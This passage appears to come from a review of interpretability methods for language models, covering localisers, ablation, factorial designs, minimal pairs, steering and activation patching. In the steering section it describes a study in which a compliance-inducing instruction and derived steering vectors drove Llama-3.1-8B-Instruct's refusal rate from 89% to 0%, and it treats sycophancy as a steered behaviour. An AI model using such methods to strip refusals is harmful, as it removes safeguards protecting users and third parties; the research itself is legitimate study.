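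This could explain the social results but not the arithmetic ones, since the arithmetic localiser had 100 questions per condition. It could also explain why ablating the arithmetic units did more harm on social tasks than ablating the social units. If the list of units from ten stories is mostly noise, ablating them is much like ablating random units, and ablating a more reliable list from any contrast could do more damage.

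Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, rebuilt the social localiser, using GPT-5 to write 100 items per condition from the original stories. They added control conditions that describe people without requiring the reader to infer a belief, and others that require inferring a mechanical cause, such as why a bottle of soda shattered in a freezer. They recorded activations only at the last token before the answer. Another of their localisers, based on economic games, keeps the story the same and changes the question. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money Ben now has.

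Across 20 models and all their localisers, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks slightly more than ablating units with *t* near zero. The regression estimate for the extra harm was 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11), which on the usual logit scale is a little over one percentage point for a model with 70% accuracy. The estimate for the whole drop was 0.25, so about three quarters of the damage also occurred with the comparison units. Most of the extra harm came from the belief and game localisers. In 13 of the models, ablating the units selected by these two localisers impaired entity tracking, a task of remembering which objects are in which boxes, about as much as the social tasks. Someone reading a false-belief story has to remember where the object is as well as what the character saw, and a false-photograph story about a bus timetable probably requires less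 tracking of objects.

Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the number of items, the controls, the token position and the benchmarks together, so we can't tell from their small positive result which change helped. They also tested a stricter use of the controls, scoring each unit on its weakest difference between any target condition and any control condition, but this made no credible difference to the damage from ablation. Rerunning their localiser with ten items per condition, and then with activations averaged over tokens, would be an easy way to separate the effects of item number and token position.

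Averaging activations over the prompt may well be misleading. About a third of the words in the Garcia prompt are instructions that are the same in every story, and the family's belief matters only towards the end, when the model has to answer. For a sum, the most important position is the one just before the answer, and averaging mixes it with all the others. The average can also depend on the length of the prompt. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) describes a unit in Qwen3-8B that accounts for 99.98% of the variance in activations from layer 6 onwards, with more than half of its squared activation on the first token. If a unit has an activation of 1,000 on the first token and almost nothing elsewhere, its average is about 50 over a 20-token prompt and about 40 over a 25-token one. In any model that reads numbers digit by digit, that average would differ between hard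 and easy sums only because hard sums are longer.

The contrast may be too narrow. Jamaa and colleagues point out that the hard and easy questions include only addition and subtraction, and they recommend adding multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks. MATH covers geometry and probability, where skill at three-digit sums may not help much. But narrow materials can still identify neurons that matter for a wider range of tasks. Han and colleagues used their minimal pairs to select neurons separately for each of 20 formal tasks, such as adding two numbers or predicting the output of a short program. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on the other formal tasks by 32.0% on average, and on tasks from other domains by 3.0%. Their control for 86 + 15 is 86 + 16, which is equally difficult, so the contrast traces the answer through the network. The hard-versus-easy contrast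 instead cancels out the processing that hard and easy sums share.

These experiments also suggest that there was something local to find, at least for arithmetic. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. When Han and colleagues set the selected 0.1% of its MLP neurons to zero, the same kind of ablation that Jamaa and colleagues used, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on other formal tasks and by 0.7 in other domains. The model therefore has components that matter more for formal reasoning than for other things. The borrowed localiser could have missed them because of its contrast, or because it averages over tokens, ignores the output, or selects units from each block's output instead of inside the MLP. The two studies differ in all four ways, so comparing them can't separate their effects. The tests also differ, because the problems in MATH take more steps than the short ones Han and colleagues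 used.

The evidence on social inference doesn't rule out any of the explanations. Social inference gave the weakest result of the four domains that Han and colleagues studied. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The capability may be more spread out than arithmetic, or it may not be a single capability. The nine social tasks include inferring that somebody who won a competition is joyful, working out who is whose boss, and judging whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's package. People would call all of these tasks social, but they may not share much machinery.

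### A subspace for logical inference

A capability might also be compact but spread across many units. Imagine that a model with 4,096 units per layer represents "this argument is valid" as a direction in its activation vector, with equal weight on every unit. Each weight is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so moving the vector by 10 along that direction changes each unit by only about 0.16. A localiser that scores units one at a time could easily miss the direction, and ablating 1% of the units would remove only 1% of the signal.

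Kean and Boix-Adsera therefore searched for directions instead of units. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of directions. At a chosen layer, the method replaces the activation vector *h* at every token with

*μ* + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average activation on unrelated text and the columns of *U* are the *k* directions to keep. Everything outside the subspace is set to its average. An optimiser adjusts *U* until the model's output distribution on the target task is as close as possible to that of the intact model, and the researchers repeat this for different values of *k* to find the smallest that works. To ablate the subspace, they replace *UU*ᵀ with *I* − *UU*ᵀ, which removes those directions and keeps the rest.

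The target task was to judge whether a short argument is valid. In one item, the premises are that a desk is pink and that it is pink if it is cool, and the conclusion is that it is cool. The correct answer is 2, for invalid. The 10,720 items are split equally between valid and invalid forms, and half of them contain made-up words, so the model can't rely on whether a conclusion sounds plausible. Two directions at layer 22 in Qwen3-8B and one at layer 21 in Gemma-4-12B were enough to keep accuracy almost at its original level. Removing only those directions lowered the models' average accuracy from 99% to 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The effect was the same for made-up words and for ways of phrasing the rule that the optimiser had not seen.

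The researchers used control tasks only after choosing these directions, to test what else the two interventions affected. The models had to recall which of two words had been in a list, answer general knowledge questions, name the ink colour of a colour word, and multiply one-digit numbers. Removing the logic directions left accuracy on these tasks largely unchanged, and the models could still predict ordinary text. When the researchers kept only the logic directions, the models failed these tasks.

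One control task in this battery, PrOntoQA, could initially be solved without the reasoning it was meant to test. It requires deductions about invented categories. For instance, if all blints are snicks and Hannah is a blint, then Hannah is a snick. In an earlier version, every question whose answer was "false" asked about a category that the premises never mentioned. Answering "true" whenever the queried category appeared in the premises, and "false" otherwise, was therefore correct on all 800 questions. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version, but 73.6% after the researchers rewrote it so that every queried category appears in the premises. On the old version, a model that had lost its ability to deduce could have passed by looking for a word, and the researchers might have concluded that multi-step deduction does not depend on the logic directions. On the corrected version, keeping only these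 directions impaired performance, and so did removing them.

The other check tested whether the subspace just carried the choice between the labels 1 and 2, which most of the tasks, including the logic task, use as answers. The researchers gave the models the same general knowledge questions with the labels A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the logic directions reduced accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B, so the "logic" subspace at that depth was a subspace for writing the answer. It did not have that role at layer 22, where the model could still answer the questions with either pair of labels after the directions were removed.

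The results from the middle layers are strong evidence that a few directions carry something that the logic task needs and the other tasks don't. Some of this selectivity is expected, though, because the directions are so few. Keeping only one or two out of about 4,000 would ruin nearly any other task, and removing one or two would usually do little harm. It is also uncertain whether these directions perform the inference. In Qwen, the two-dimensional subspace separates valid from invalid arguments, and a simple linear classifier can read validity from the whole layer at about the same depth. Earlier layers, which the intervention doesn't change, may already have computed the answer, and the subspace may only pass it on.

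None of the control tasks can distinguish these possibilities, because none uses the same arguments. A closer match would use the same three sentences about the desk with a different question, such as whether the first sentence mentions the "if" part of the rule or the "then" part, much as the game localiser uses two questions about Nora and Ben. Kean and Boix-Adsera also propose matched tasks as a next step. If removing the directions spoiled the judgement of validity but not the answer to the simpler question, the directions would not be needed for reading the premises. Showing that they take part in the inference, rather than only carrying its result, would still require intervening on the steps before the verdict.

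## What happens when the control differs in several properties?

Most of the controls described so far differ from their targets in more than one way. Hard sums contain more digits than easy ones, and sentences contain more common words than strings of non-words do. A little algebra shows how such differences enter a unit's score. Suppose that a unit's activation on an input *x* is a weighted sum of the input's properties:

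*a*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*)

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the amount of property *k* in the input. It might be 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for anything else, or it might be the average number of tokens per word. The weight *w*ₖ is how much the activation changes when that property increases by one. Averaging the activation over the targets, averaging it over the controls and subtracting gives

score = Σ *w*ₖ Δ*f*ₖ

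where Δ*f*ₖ is the average amount of property *k* in the targets minus its average in the controls. A property drops out if the two sets match on it (Δ*f*ₖ = 0) or if the unit doesn't respond to it (*w*ₖ = 0). Every other property contributes, and the score is only their total.

For example, suppose that the targets have sentence structure and the controls don't, and that each word in the controls takes up two more tokens on average. A unit that responds only to structure, with a weight of 2, scores 2 × 1 = 2. A unit that responds only to the number of tokens, with a weight of −1, scores −1 × −2 = 2, so the localiser ranks the two units equally.

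Collecting more inputs doesn't solve this. Chance differences between targets and controls shrink as the sample grows, but a confound remains. If a confound shifts a unit's mean by a fifth of a standard deviation, the unit's expected *t* is 2.2 with 240 items per condition and 6.9 with 2,400, so the larger sample makes the unit more likely to reach the top 1%. Adding contrasts helps if they differ in different properties. Each contrast gives one equation, so finding a unit's weights on five properties takes at least five contrasts with different combinations of Δ*f*ₖ.

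### What separates sentences from non-words

Besides word meaning and sentence structure, sentences and non-words differ in how common their tokens are, how well a language model can predict the next token, and how many tokens make up a word. Invented words need more tokens because a tokeniser builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that are common in text. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-4o's tokeniser, which keeps "glass" as one token but splits the invented Italian word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". It splits another invented word, "mesetta", into "mes" and "etta". Non-words can therefore carry some meaning, since -etta is a real Italian ending that means "small".

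How much meaning non-words carry may also depend on the reader. Chen and colleagues compared five language models with 60 Italian speakers who had chosen which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. The speakers' choices matched those of fastText, a simpler model that represents a word by its letter sequences, 66.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the spelling evidently suggested some meaning to them. The language models matched the speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one of the ten results was reliably above chance. If models get different cues from non-words than people do, using the same materials in a brain scanner and in a model doesn't guarantee the same contrast.

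*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes non-words that are a closer match for a language model. The researchers shuffled tokens between real words but kept each in its usual position, such as "ing" at the end. The models represented these non-words differently from real words, so whether something is a word affects a model's activations even when the tokens match. A localiser could use these non-words to remove differences in token count and frequency, but differences in predictability would remain, because "ing" is a likely continuation of "direct" but not of most other tokens.

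### Crossing two properties

The factorial design that *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* recommended for brain imaging can separate word meaning from sentence structure. It needs all four combinations: sentences (S) have both, scrambled words (W) have only meaning, Jabberwocky (J) has only structure, and non-words (N) have neither. Here are the average responses of three invented units:

| Unit | S | W | J | N | S − N | S − W − J + N |
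| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word unit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Additive unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Combination unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The word unit, the additive unit and the combination unit all have the same score in a localiser that contrasts sentences with non-words. The word unit responds to real words in any order. The additive unit's response rises by 1 for real words and by 1 for structure. The combination unit responds only when both are present, as a unit that represents the meaning of a whole sentence might.

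Intermediate conditions help only if the researcher combines them correctly. The overall effect of words, the average of S and W minus the average of J and N, is 2 for the word unit and 1 for each of the others. The overall effect of structure, the average of S and J minus the average of W and N, is 0 for the word unit and 1 for each of the others. These two effects always add up to S − N, and they can't distinguish the additive unit from the combination unit. The interaction, S − W − J + N, can distinguish them. It measures how much more structure adds to real words (S − W) than to invented ones (J − N).

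A researcher has to calculate these effects for each unit, not from an average like the one AlKhamissi and colleagues reported. If half the units respond (2, 2, 0, 0) and half respond (2, 0, 2, 0), their average is (2, 1, 1, 0), which is the same as the profile of the additive unit.

The interaction must also be calculated from signed activations. For example, an additive unit might have activations of 1 on sentences, 0 on scrambled words, 0 on Jabberwocky and −1 on non-words. Its interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. Taking magnitudes, as the language localiser does, changes the −1 to 1 and the interaction to 2, even though the unit is additive.

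The interaction is also noisier than S − N. It combines four averages instead of two, which doubles its variance if the conditions are equally variable. Measuring it as precisely as S − N therefore takes twice as many items per condition and twice as many conditions, so a localiser with 480 items in total would need 1,920.

The design separates only the two properties that it crosses. The other differences between sentences and non-words are still there, distributed over the four conditions roughly as follows:

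| Property | Sentences | Scrambled words | Jabberwocky | Non-words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per word | few | few | more | more |
| Common words | many | many | some | some |
| Predictability of the next token | high | low | low | low |

The number of tokens follows the same pattern as word meaning, so what looks like a word unit may be responding to how the tokeniser divides the text. Predictability is a more serious problem because its pattern resembles that of a combination unit. A model can often predict the next word of a sentence, but removing either the real words or their order makes this much harder. A unit that responds to predictability could therefore show a large interaction without representing the meaning of a sentence. A familiar list, such as the days of the week, could test this because it is predictable but has no sentence structure.

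Conditions with the same label can also differ in content. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' four-way comparison, the non-word condition (N) is scrambled Jabberwocky, and the example includes the real words "was", "during" and "the". The example from their localiser, which begins "ot momp vo detlerence", has hardly any real words. N therefore matches sentences somewhat more closely in the four-way comparison than in the localiser.

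Brain researchers have looked for designs in which the conditions differ in fewer properties. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* describes a reading experiment with eight conditions, including the usual four, backward sentences and nonsense sentences. Each of 192 items has an intact, a backward, a nonsense and a Jabberwocky version. Comparing versions of the same item removes much of the variation between sentences.

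*Lists with and without Syntax* (Law and Pylkkänen, 2021) measured responses to the same three nouns, such as "lamps, dolls, guitars", in a sentence about an eccentric man who hoarded them and at the end of a longer list. Neighbouring nouns don't form a phrase in either case, but in the sentence they belong to a larger structure. Brain activity was higher in the sentence from about 250 milliseconds. A researcher could use the same design on a language model by recording activations at the same token, "guitars", in both contexts. The comparison would be less strict, because attention heads can copy information about the eccentric man to that position.

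In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) varied word meaning and sentence structure independently in the inputs to language models. They measured how similarly different models represent a set of inputs, not which units respond. The similarity fell when they disrupted either property, which suggests that both substantially affect the activations that a localiser compares.

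### Structure or familiar text?

Invented words can also test a specific confound after researchers have selected their components. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compared two kinds of grammar. A hierarchical grammar builds sentences out of phrases, as natural languages do, so "a woman reads a chapter" is correct and "a woman reads chapter a" is wrong. A linear grammar follows a rule about word position, such as putting "doesn't" fifth, which makes "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" correct. A model received ten labelled examples and then had to judge a new sentence.

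For each grammar, the team selected the 1% of neurons whose change between a correct and a wrong sentence should most affect the model's answer. Hierarchical grammars shared more of these neurons with each other than with linear grammars. Ablating the hierarchical neurons also harmed hierarchical judgements more than ablating the linear ones did, although two of the six models didn't show this.

Hierarchical sentences are common in the text that models learn from, while sentences with "doesn't" in fifth place are almost absent. The neurons might therefore respond to familiar text instead of hierarchical structure. To test this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced every English word with an invented one and kept the grammars. If the neurons depended on familiar text, those found with hierarchical English sentences should have mattered little for invented words. But they overlapped strongly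 with the neurons found using hierarchical sentences of invented words, and ablating them lowered accuracy on those sentences more than on linear sentences of invented words.

This is good evidence against the explanation from familiar text, but another difference remains even with the new words. In every hierarchical grammar, the team made the wrong sentence by swapping the last two words of the correct one. For the linear rules that insert a word, they made it by moving that word to the end. A neuron that detects a swapped ending could therefore appear in all the hierarchical sets, whether the words are English or invented. The existing data could test this, because one linear grammar reverses the word order and its wrong sentences also have their last two words swapped. If the swap explains the overlap, this grammar should share more neurons with the hierarchical grammars than the insertion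 rules do.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small way, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". The two inputs share most properties, including topic, length and nearly all their words, but they still differ in whether they are grammatical and in which verb they contain. If every subject in the set were plural, a unit that simply responds to "are" would score highly.

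Including singular subjects solves this, because the set then has all four combinations:

| | are | is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the keys | grammatical | ungrammatical |
| the key | ungrammatical | grammatical |

This is a factorial design in which grammaticality is the interaction between the number of the subject and the number of the verb. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 whenever the verb is "are" and 0 whenever it is "is". Its average activation is 1 on both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences, so its score is 0. Only a unit whose response depends on the subject and the verb together can have a high score.

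Kryvosheieva and colleagues used minimal pairs for all 67 of their grammatical contrasts. One of their results shows that the particular word changed has little effect on which units are selected. They tested agreement between a determiner and a noun with two sets of pairs, one changing the number of the noun and the other changing the determiner. The units selected from the two sets overlapped by 86.05%. Units that responded only to plural nouns or only to the word "these" should have been selected from just one of the sets.

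The contrast formula also explains the result of the team's check with shuffled labels. Dividing grammatical sentences at random into two groups makes every Δ*f*ₖ zero on average, so the two lists of selected units overlapped by only 1.03%, almost exactly chance. Lists from two halves of a real contrast overlapped by 63% to 95%.

A high overlap between halves shows that the selection is repeatable, but a confound can also produce it. If ungrammatical sentences were always longer, both halves would yield the same length-sensitive units. Program-generated sentences based on templates carry this risk, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared their units with those selected using three other collections of sentence pairs. The overlap was again above chance (*p* = 0.03). For a collection of 40 naturalistic sentence pairs, it even exceeded the overlap between that collection's own halves, probably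 because 20 pairs are too few for a stable selection.

Consistency also doesn't indicate how much a model depends on the units. Across the 67 phenomena, the team found no significant relationship between how consistently they could select the units and how much ablating them lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, against 1.68 for random units, but two models account for much of this average. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but averaged 3.9 in the other five and was only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences are evidently easy to find in all seven models, but only some of the models rely on them much.

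### A control for surprise

Even in a perfect minimal pair, grammaticality is confounded with probability, and better matching can't remove this confound. A model passes a test of grammar by giving the ungrammatical sentence a lower probability, so a unit that responds to any unlikely word will distinguish the two sentences just as well as a unit that tracks grammatical agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a control called BLiMP-Lex. They took grammatical sentences and replaced a noun or a verb with another of similar length and frequency, then checked by hand that each result was still grammatical. The new sentence means something different and may be odd, but it breaks no rule of syntax. They selected units from about 1,000 such noun pairs and about 1,000 verb pairs, and compared them with the agreement units:

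| Agreement units compared with | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Units for other types of agreement | 15.26% to 23.17% |
| Units for replaced words (BLiMP-Lex) | 13.33% |
| Units for other grammatical phenomena | 5.72% to 8.23% |
| A random selection | 1% |

The paper concludes that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because 13.33% is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is only about two points below the lowest of those figures, and agreement units overlap much more with units for a changed noun or verb than with units for most other grammatical errors. This would be expected if much of the shared response were to an unexpected word. Another possible explanation is that agreement errors and word replacements both change a single word, while many other errors change word order or the structure of a question.

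The overlap between types of agreement is still higher, so a general response to surprise probably doesn't account for all of it. A stricter control would match surprise by measuring the probability the model assigns to each agreement error and choosing a replacement word with the same probability in the same position. Units that respond more to the error than to the replacement would be better candidates for processing agreement.

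### Replacing the control text

Few studies keep the targets the same and change only the controls, although this is the most direct way to learn how much the choice of control matters. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) did so for a steering method, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The study used features instead of units. A feature is a direction in the model's activation space. Features are found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations so that only a few features are active at once.

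The method looks for edges, meaning pairs of features in successive recorded layers that are active on the same input and point in similar directions. Each edge's score is the share of target prompts on which it appears minus the share of control prompts on which it appears. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges as a circuit and averages their features into a steering vector for each layer.

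Saadatinia and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B on toxicity and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. The toxicity controls were harmless web text, and the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice survey questions. The table shows how many of the original 30 edges remained when the controls changed (calculated from the overlaps in the paper) and how much steering reduced the probability of the behaviour.

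| Control text | Toxicity: edges kept | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edges kept | Sycophancy: reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 30 | 0.167 | 30 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 27 | 0.191 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 16 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web pages | 4 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

For toxicity, using general web pages as the control replaced 26 of the 30 edges, but steering kept about 70% of its effect. For sycophancy, using unrelated text as the control left none of the original edges, and steering had no effect.

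The contrast formula explains the second result. An edge for the multiple-choice format might appear on every survey question and no Wikipedia passages, while an edge for sycophancy might appear on 60% of the survey questions and 5% of Wikipedia passages. The format edge then scores 1.00 and the sycophancy edge 0.55. If there are at least 30 format edges like this, the circuit will include no sycophancy edges like this one. With controls in the same format, the format edge scores 1 − 1 = 0. The sycophancy edge may score only 0.2, because it also appears on 40% of the controls, but far fewer edges will score higher than it does.

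Format doesn't explain why a new sample of the same kind kept only 10 edges and a fifth of the effect. Two random redivisions of the original material gave a reduction of 0.073, so the method doesn't always fail when the examples change. With only one new sample, we can't tell whether it was an unlucky draw or differed from the original controls in some way that mattered.

The toxicity result is more reassuring for steering than for localisation. Toxic comments differ from Wikipedia in tone and formality as well as in hostility, and a vector that makes text more formal will probably also make it less toxic. In one of the paper's examples from another model, the steered text replaces an insult with remarks about professionalism in the workplace. The averaged vectors were fairly similar across controls (cosine similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 means the same direction), which can explain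 why they had similar effects. But someone looking for the edges that produce toxic text would have found mostly different ones with the original controls than with general web pages.

For refusal, the team used a much closer match. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same harmful request twice, once normally and once with an instruction that made it comply, and recorded its features at the first word of the answer. This cancels out the topic of the request, which a contrast between harmful and harmless requests would include. Steering with the resulting vectors lowered the refusal rate from 89% to 0%. At the same strength, an older method based on harmful and harmless requests hardly changed the rate. The two methods also differ in how many layers they change and how they build the vectors, so the closer match may account for only part of the difference. The added instruction is a new confound,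 since some of the selected features may respond to it rather than to the decision to refuse.

### The cost of a closer match

Matching the control more closely removes terms from the sum Σ *w*ₖ Δ*f*ₖ, which usually makes the total smaller. Suppose a unit's mean differs by one standard deviation between sentences and nonsense, but by only 0.2 standard deviations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. With 240 items per condition, the nonsense contrast gives an expected *t* of 11. The grammatical contrast would need 25 times as many items, or 6,000 per condition, to give the same expected *t*.

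Part of this loss comes from the analysis and is avoidable. Kryvosheieva and colleagues scored units with Welch's test, which treats the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as two unrelated groups. The variation between sentences stays in the denominator, even though each sentence is paired with one that has almost the same words. A paired test subtracts the two activations within each pair, then divides the average difference by how much these differences vary. If activations vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, and an error changes them by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 500 pairs Welch's test gives a *t* of about 3.2 and the paired test about 8.9. The paired score would also rank units differently, favouring those that respond consistently to the error whatever the sentence is about.

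A narrower contrast supports a narrower claim, whichever test is used. Units that distinguish "this book" from "this books" may be units for determiner-noun agreement, but that contrast doesn't show that they matter for the rest of grammar. Extending the claim requires more contrasts, preferably with different confounds. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their selection with Russian and Chinese sentences in Gemma. The agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by about 10% on average, and those for Chinese by 2.2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. A unit in both the English and Russian sets is unlikely to have been selected because of a quirk of English words or templates.

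In a larger comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The paper takes this to mean that the model organises syntax in a way that reflects similarities between languages. However, languages with similar syntax are often related, and related languages also share vocabulary and often an alphabet, so they have many tokens in common. The highest overlap, 71.84%, was between Serbo-Croatian and Czech, both Slavic languages. Comparing languages that have similar syntax but few words in common would help show whether the overlap comes from syntax or from shared tokens.

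## Should a corrupted input be noise or a real sentence?

In activation patching, the corrupted input has to line up with the clean one token by token, and a real sentence that does so can be hard to find. Meng, Bau and colleagues avoided the search in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by adding random noise to the clean input. This works on any prompt, but the network receives an input unlike anything it was trained on.

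### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the usual procedure as three runs:

1. Clean run: the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations of the components of interest.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
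3. Patched run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored in the clean run.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching in this direction "denoising", even when the corrupted input contains no noise.

The usual score starts from the logit difference, *LD* = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), and scales it by the gap between the first two runs:

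effect = (*LD*(patched) − *LD*(corrupted)) / (*LD*(clean) − *LD*(corrupted))

Suppose *LD* is 6 in the clean run, −6 in the corrupted run and −3 in the patched run. The patch restores 3 of the 12 points lost to corruption, so the effect is 0.25. An effect of 1 means full restoration, and a negative effect means the patch pushed the model further from "Paris". A component that raises the logits of all cities equally has no effect, because its contributions cancel.

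Some researchers use the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. This can hide components that make the right answer less likely, because a probability can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability failed to reveal a harmful attention head that the logit difference detected.

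### How the two corruptions work

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name a fact's subject, such as "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its city. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They repeated each corruption with ten noise samples, since some samples may do more damage than others.

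They then restored the clean outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. The probability rose to 15.0% when these layers were in the middle of the network, about a third of the way back to its clean value. From this and related tests, they concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject.

The corruption is drastic. If embeddings are centred near zero, the noise is about three times as long as the embedding and, in 1,600 dimensions, almost perpendicular to it. Their sum is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 times as long as an ordinary embedding, and the original word accounts for only a tenth of its squared length. With noise of one standard deviation, the word would account for half. That may be why Meng and colleagues found that weaker noise barely changed the model's answers, leaving too small a gap between the clean and corrupted runs to measure anything.

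They checked their result with other kinds of noise, including noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and with an extra corrupted token after the subject. The pattern across layers stayed much the same. But every check used noise, so they couldn't show what would happen with a real sentence.

The other method, symmetric token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens. This requirement limits which examples can be used. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged text, patches only replaced words and misspellings, and discards examples where the damage changes the token count. Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of equal length for factual recall, such as "Wii MotionPlus is developed by" and "Chromebook Pixel is developed by". They used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the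 corrupted input. Noise doesn't supply a wrong answer for the logit difference, so for the noise runs they used the one from the matching pair.

### Factual recall in GPT-2

With this material, Zhang and Nanda repeated the test of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but the peak hardly stood out under replacement. Measured by either probability or logit difference, the peak was two to five times higher under noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

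Noise removes more than replacement, which leaves intact everything the two subjects share, such as being a product that some company developed. This does not necessarily make the effects larger under noise, because normalising the logit difference partly corrects for it. Suppose each component adds a fixed amount to the logit difference on the clean prompt, the opposite amount on the replaced prompt, and nothing under noise. A component that adds 2 out of a total of 8 has an effect of 4/16 under replacement and 2/8 under noise, which are equal. The scores differ only if noise damages some components more than others, or if the effect of restoring a component depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

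The second possibility is quite likely here. Zhang and Nanda also restored the MLP layers one at a time and added up the effects. Restoring the layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than this sum, so the layers' effects aren't additive. No middle layer had a strong peak when restored alone, under either corruption. The peak in the original experiment therefore depended on how many layers were restored together as well as on the noise.

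None of this shows which curve is closer to the truth, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. Their case against noise comes mostly from a different task.

### Finding the indirect object

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found a circuit for this in GPT-2 small. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads' attention away from "John", and name-mover heads copy the name they still attend to, normally "Mary".

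Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched each attention head in turn, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
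| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the logit difference as the score, the two corruptions give different results for only one head, 3.0, which noise finds and replacement misses. Noise did better here, because 3.0 is a duplicate-token head in the known circuit. Replacement may miss this head, which detects repetition, because replacing "John" with "Mary" still leaves a repeated name in the sentence. With probability as the score, the results differ more, and noise misses two heads that replacement finds. Both corruptions miss 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers.

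Head 0.10 gives the strangest result. According to Wang and colleagues, it helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first, but under noise it appears to do harm. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention had then largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embedding directly.

### Missing information or a broken mechanism?

A good corruption should remove the information the model needs without disrupting the components that use it. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When words were replaced to make another real sentence, the heads behaved the same way with the names swapped. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one.

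Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. But an intact head might also divide its attention almost equally between the two names if the model lacked information about which one occurred twice, because there would be no basis for favouring either.

Their next test is more convincing. The name movers depend largely on the S-inhibition heads, so restoring the clean outputs of those heads should supply the missing information. The normalised logit difference recovered fully under replacement, to 1.04, but reached only 0.49 under noise, where the attention of the name movers didn't return to normal. If noise had only removed information that reaches the name movers through the S-inhibition heads, the two results should have been about the same. Something else must have been interfering, and Zhang and Nanda suggest that further corrupted signals reach the name movers by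 other routes.

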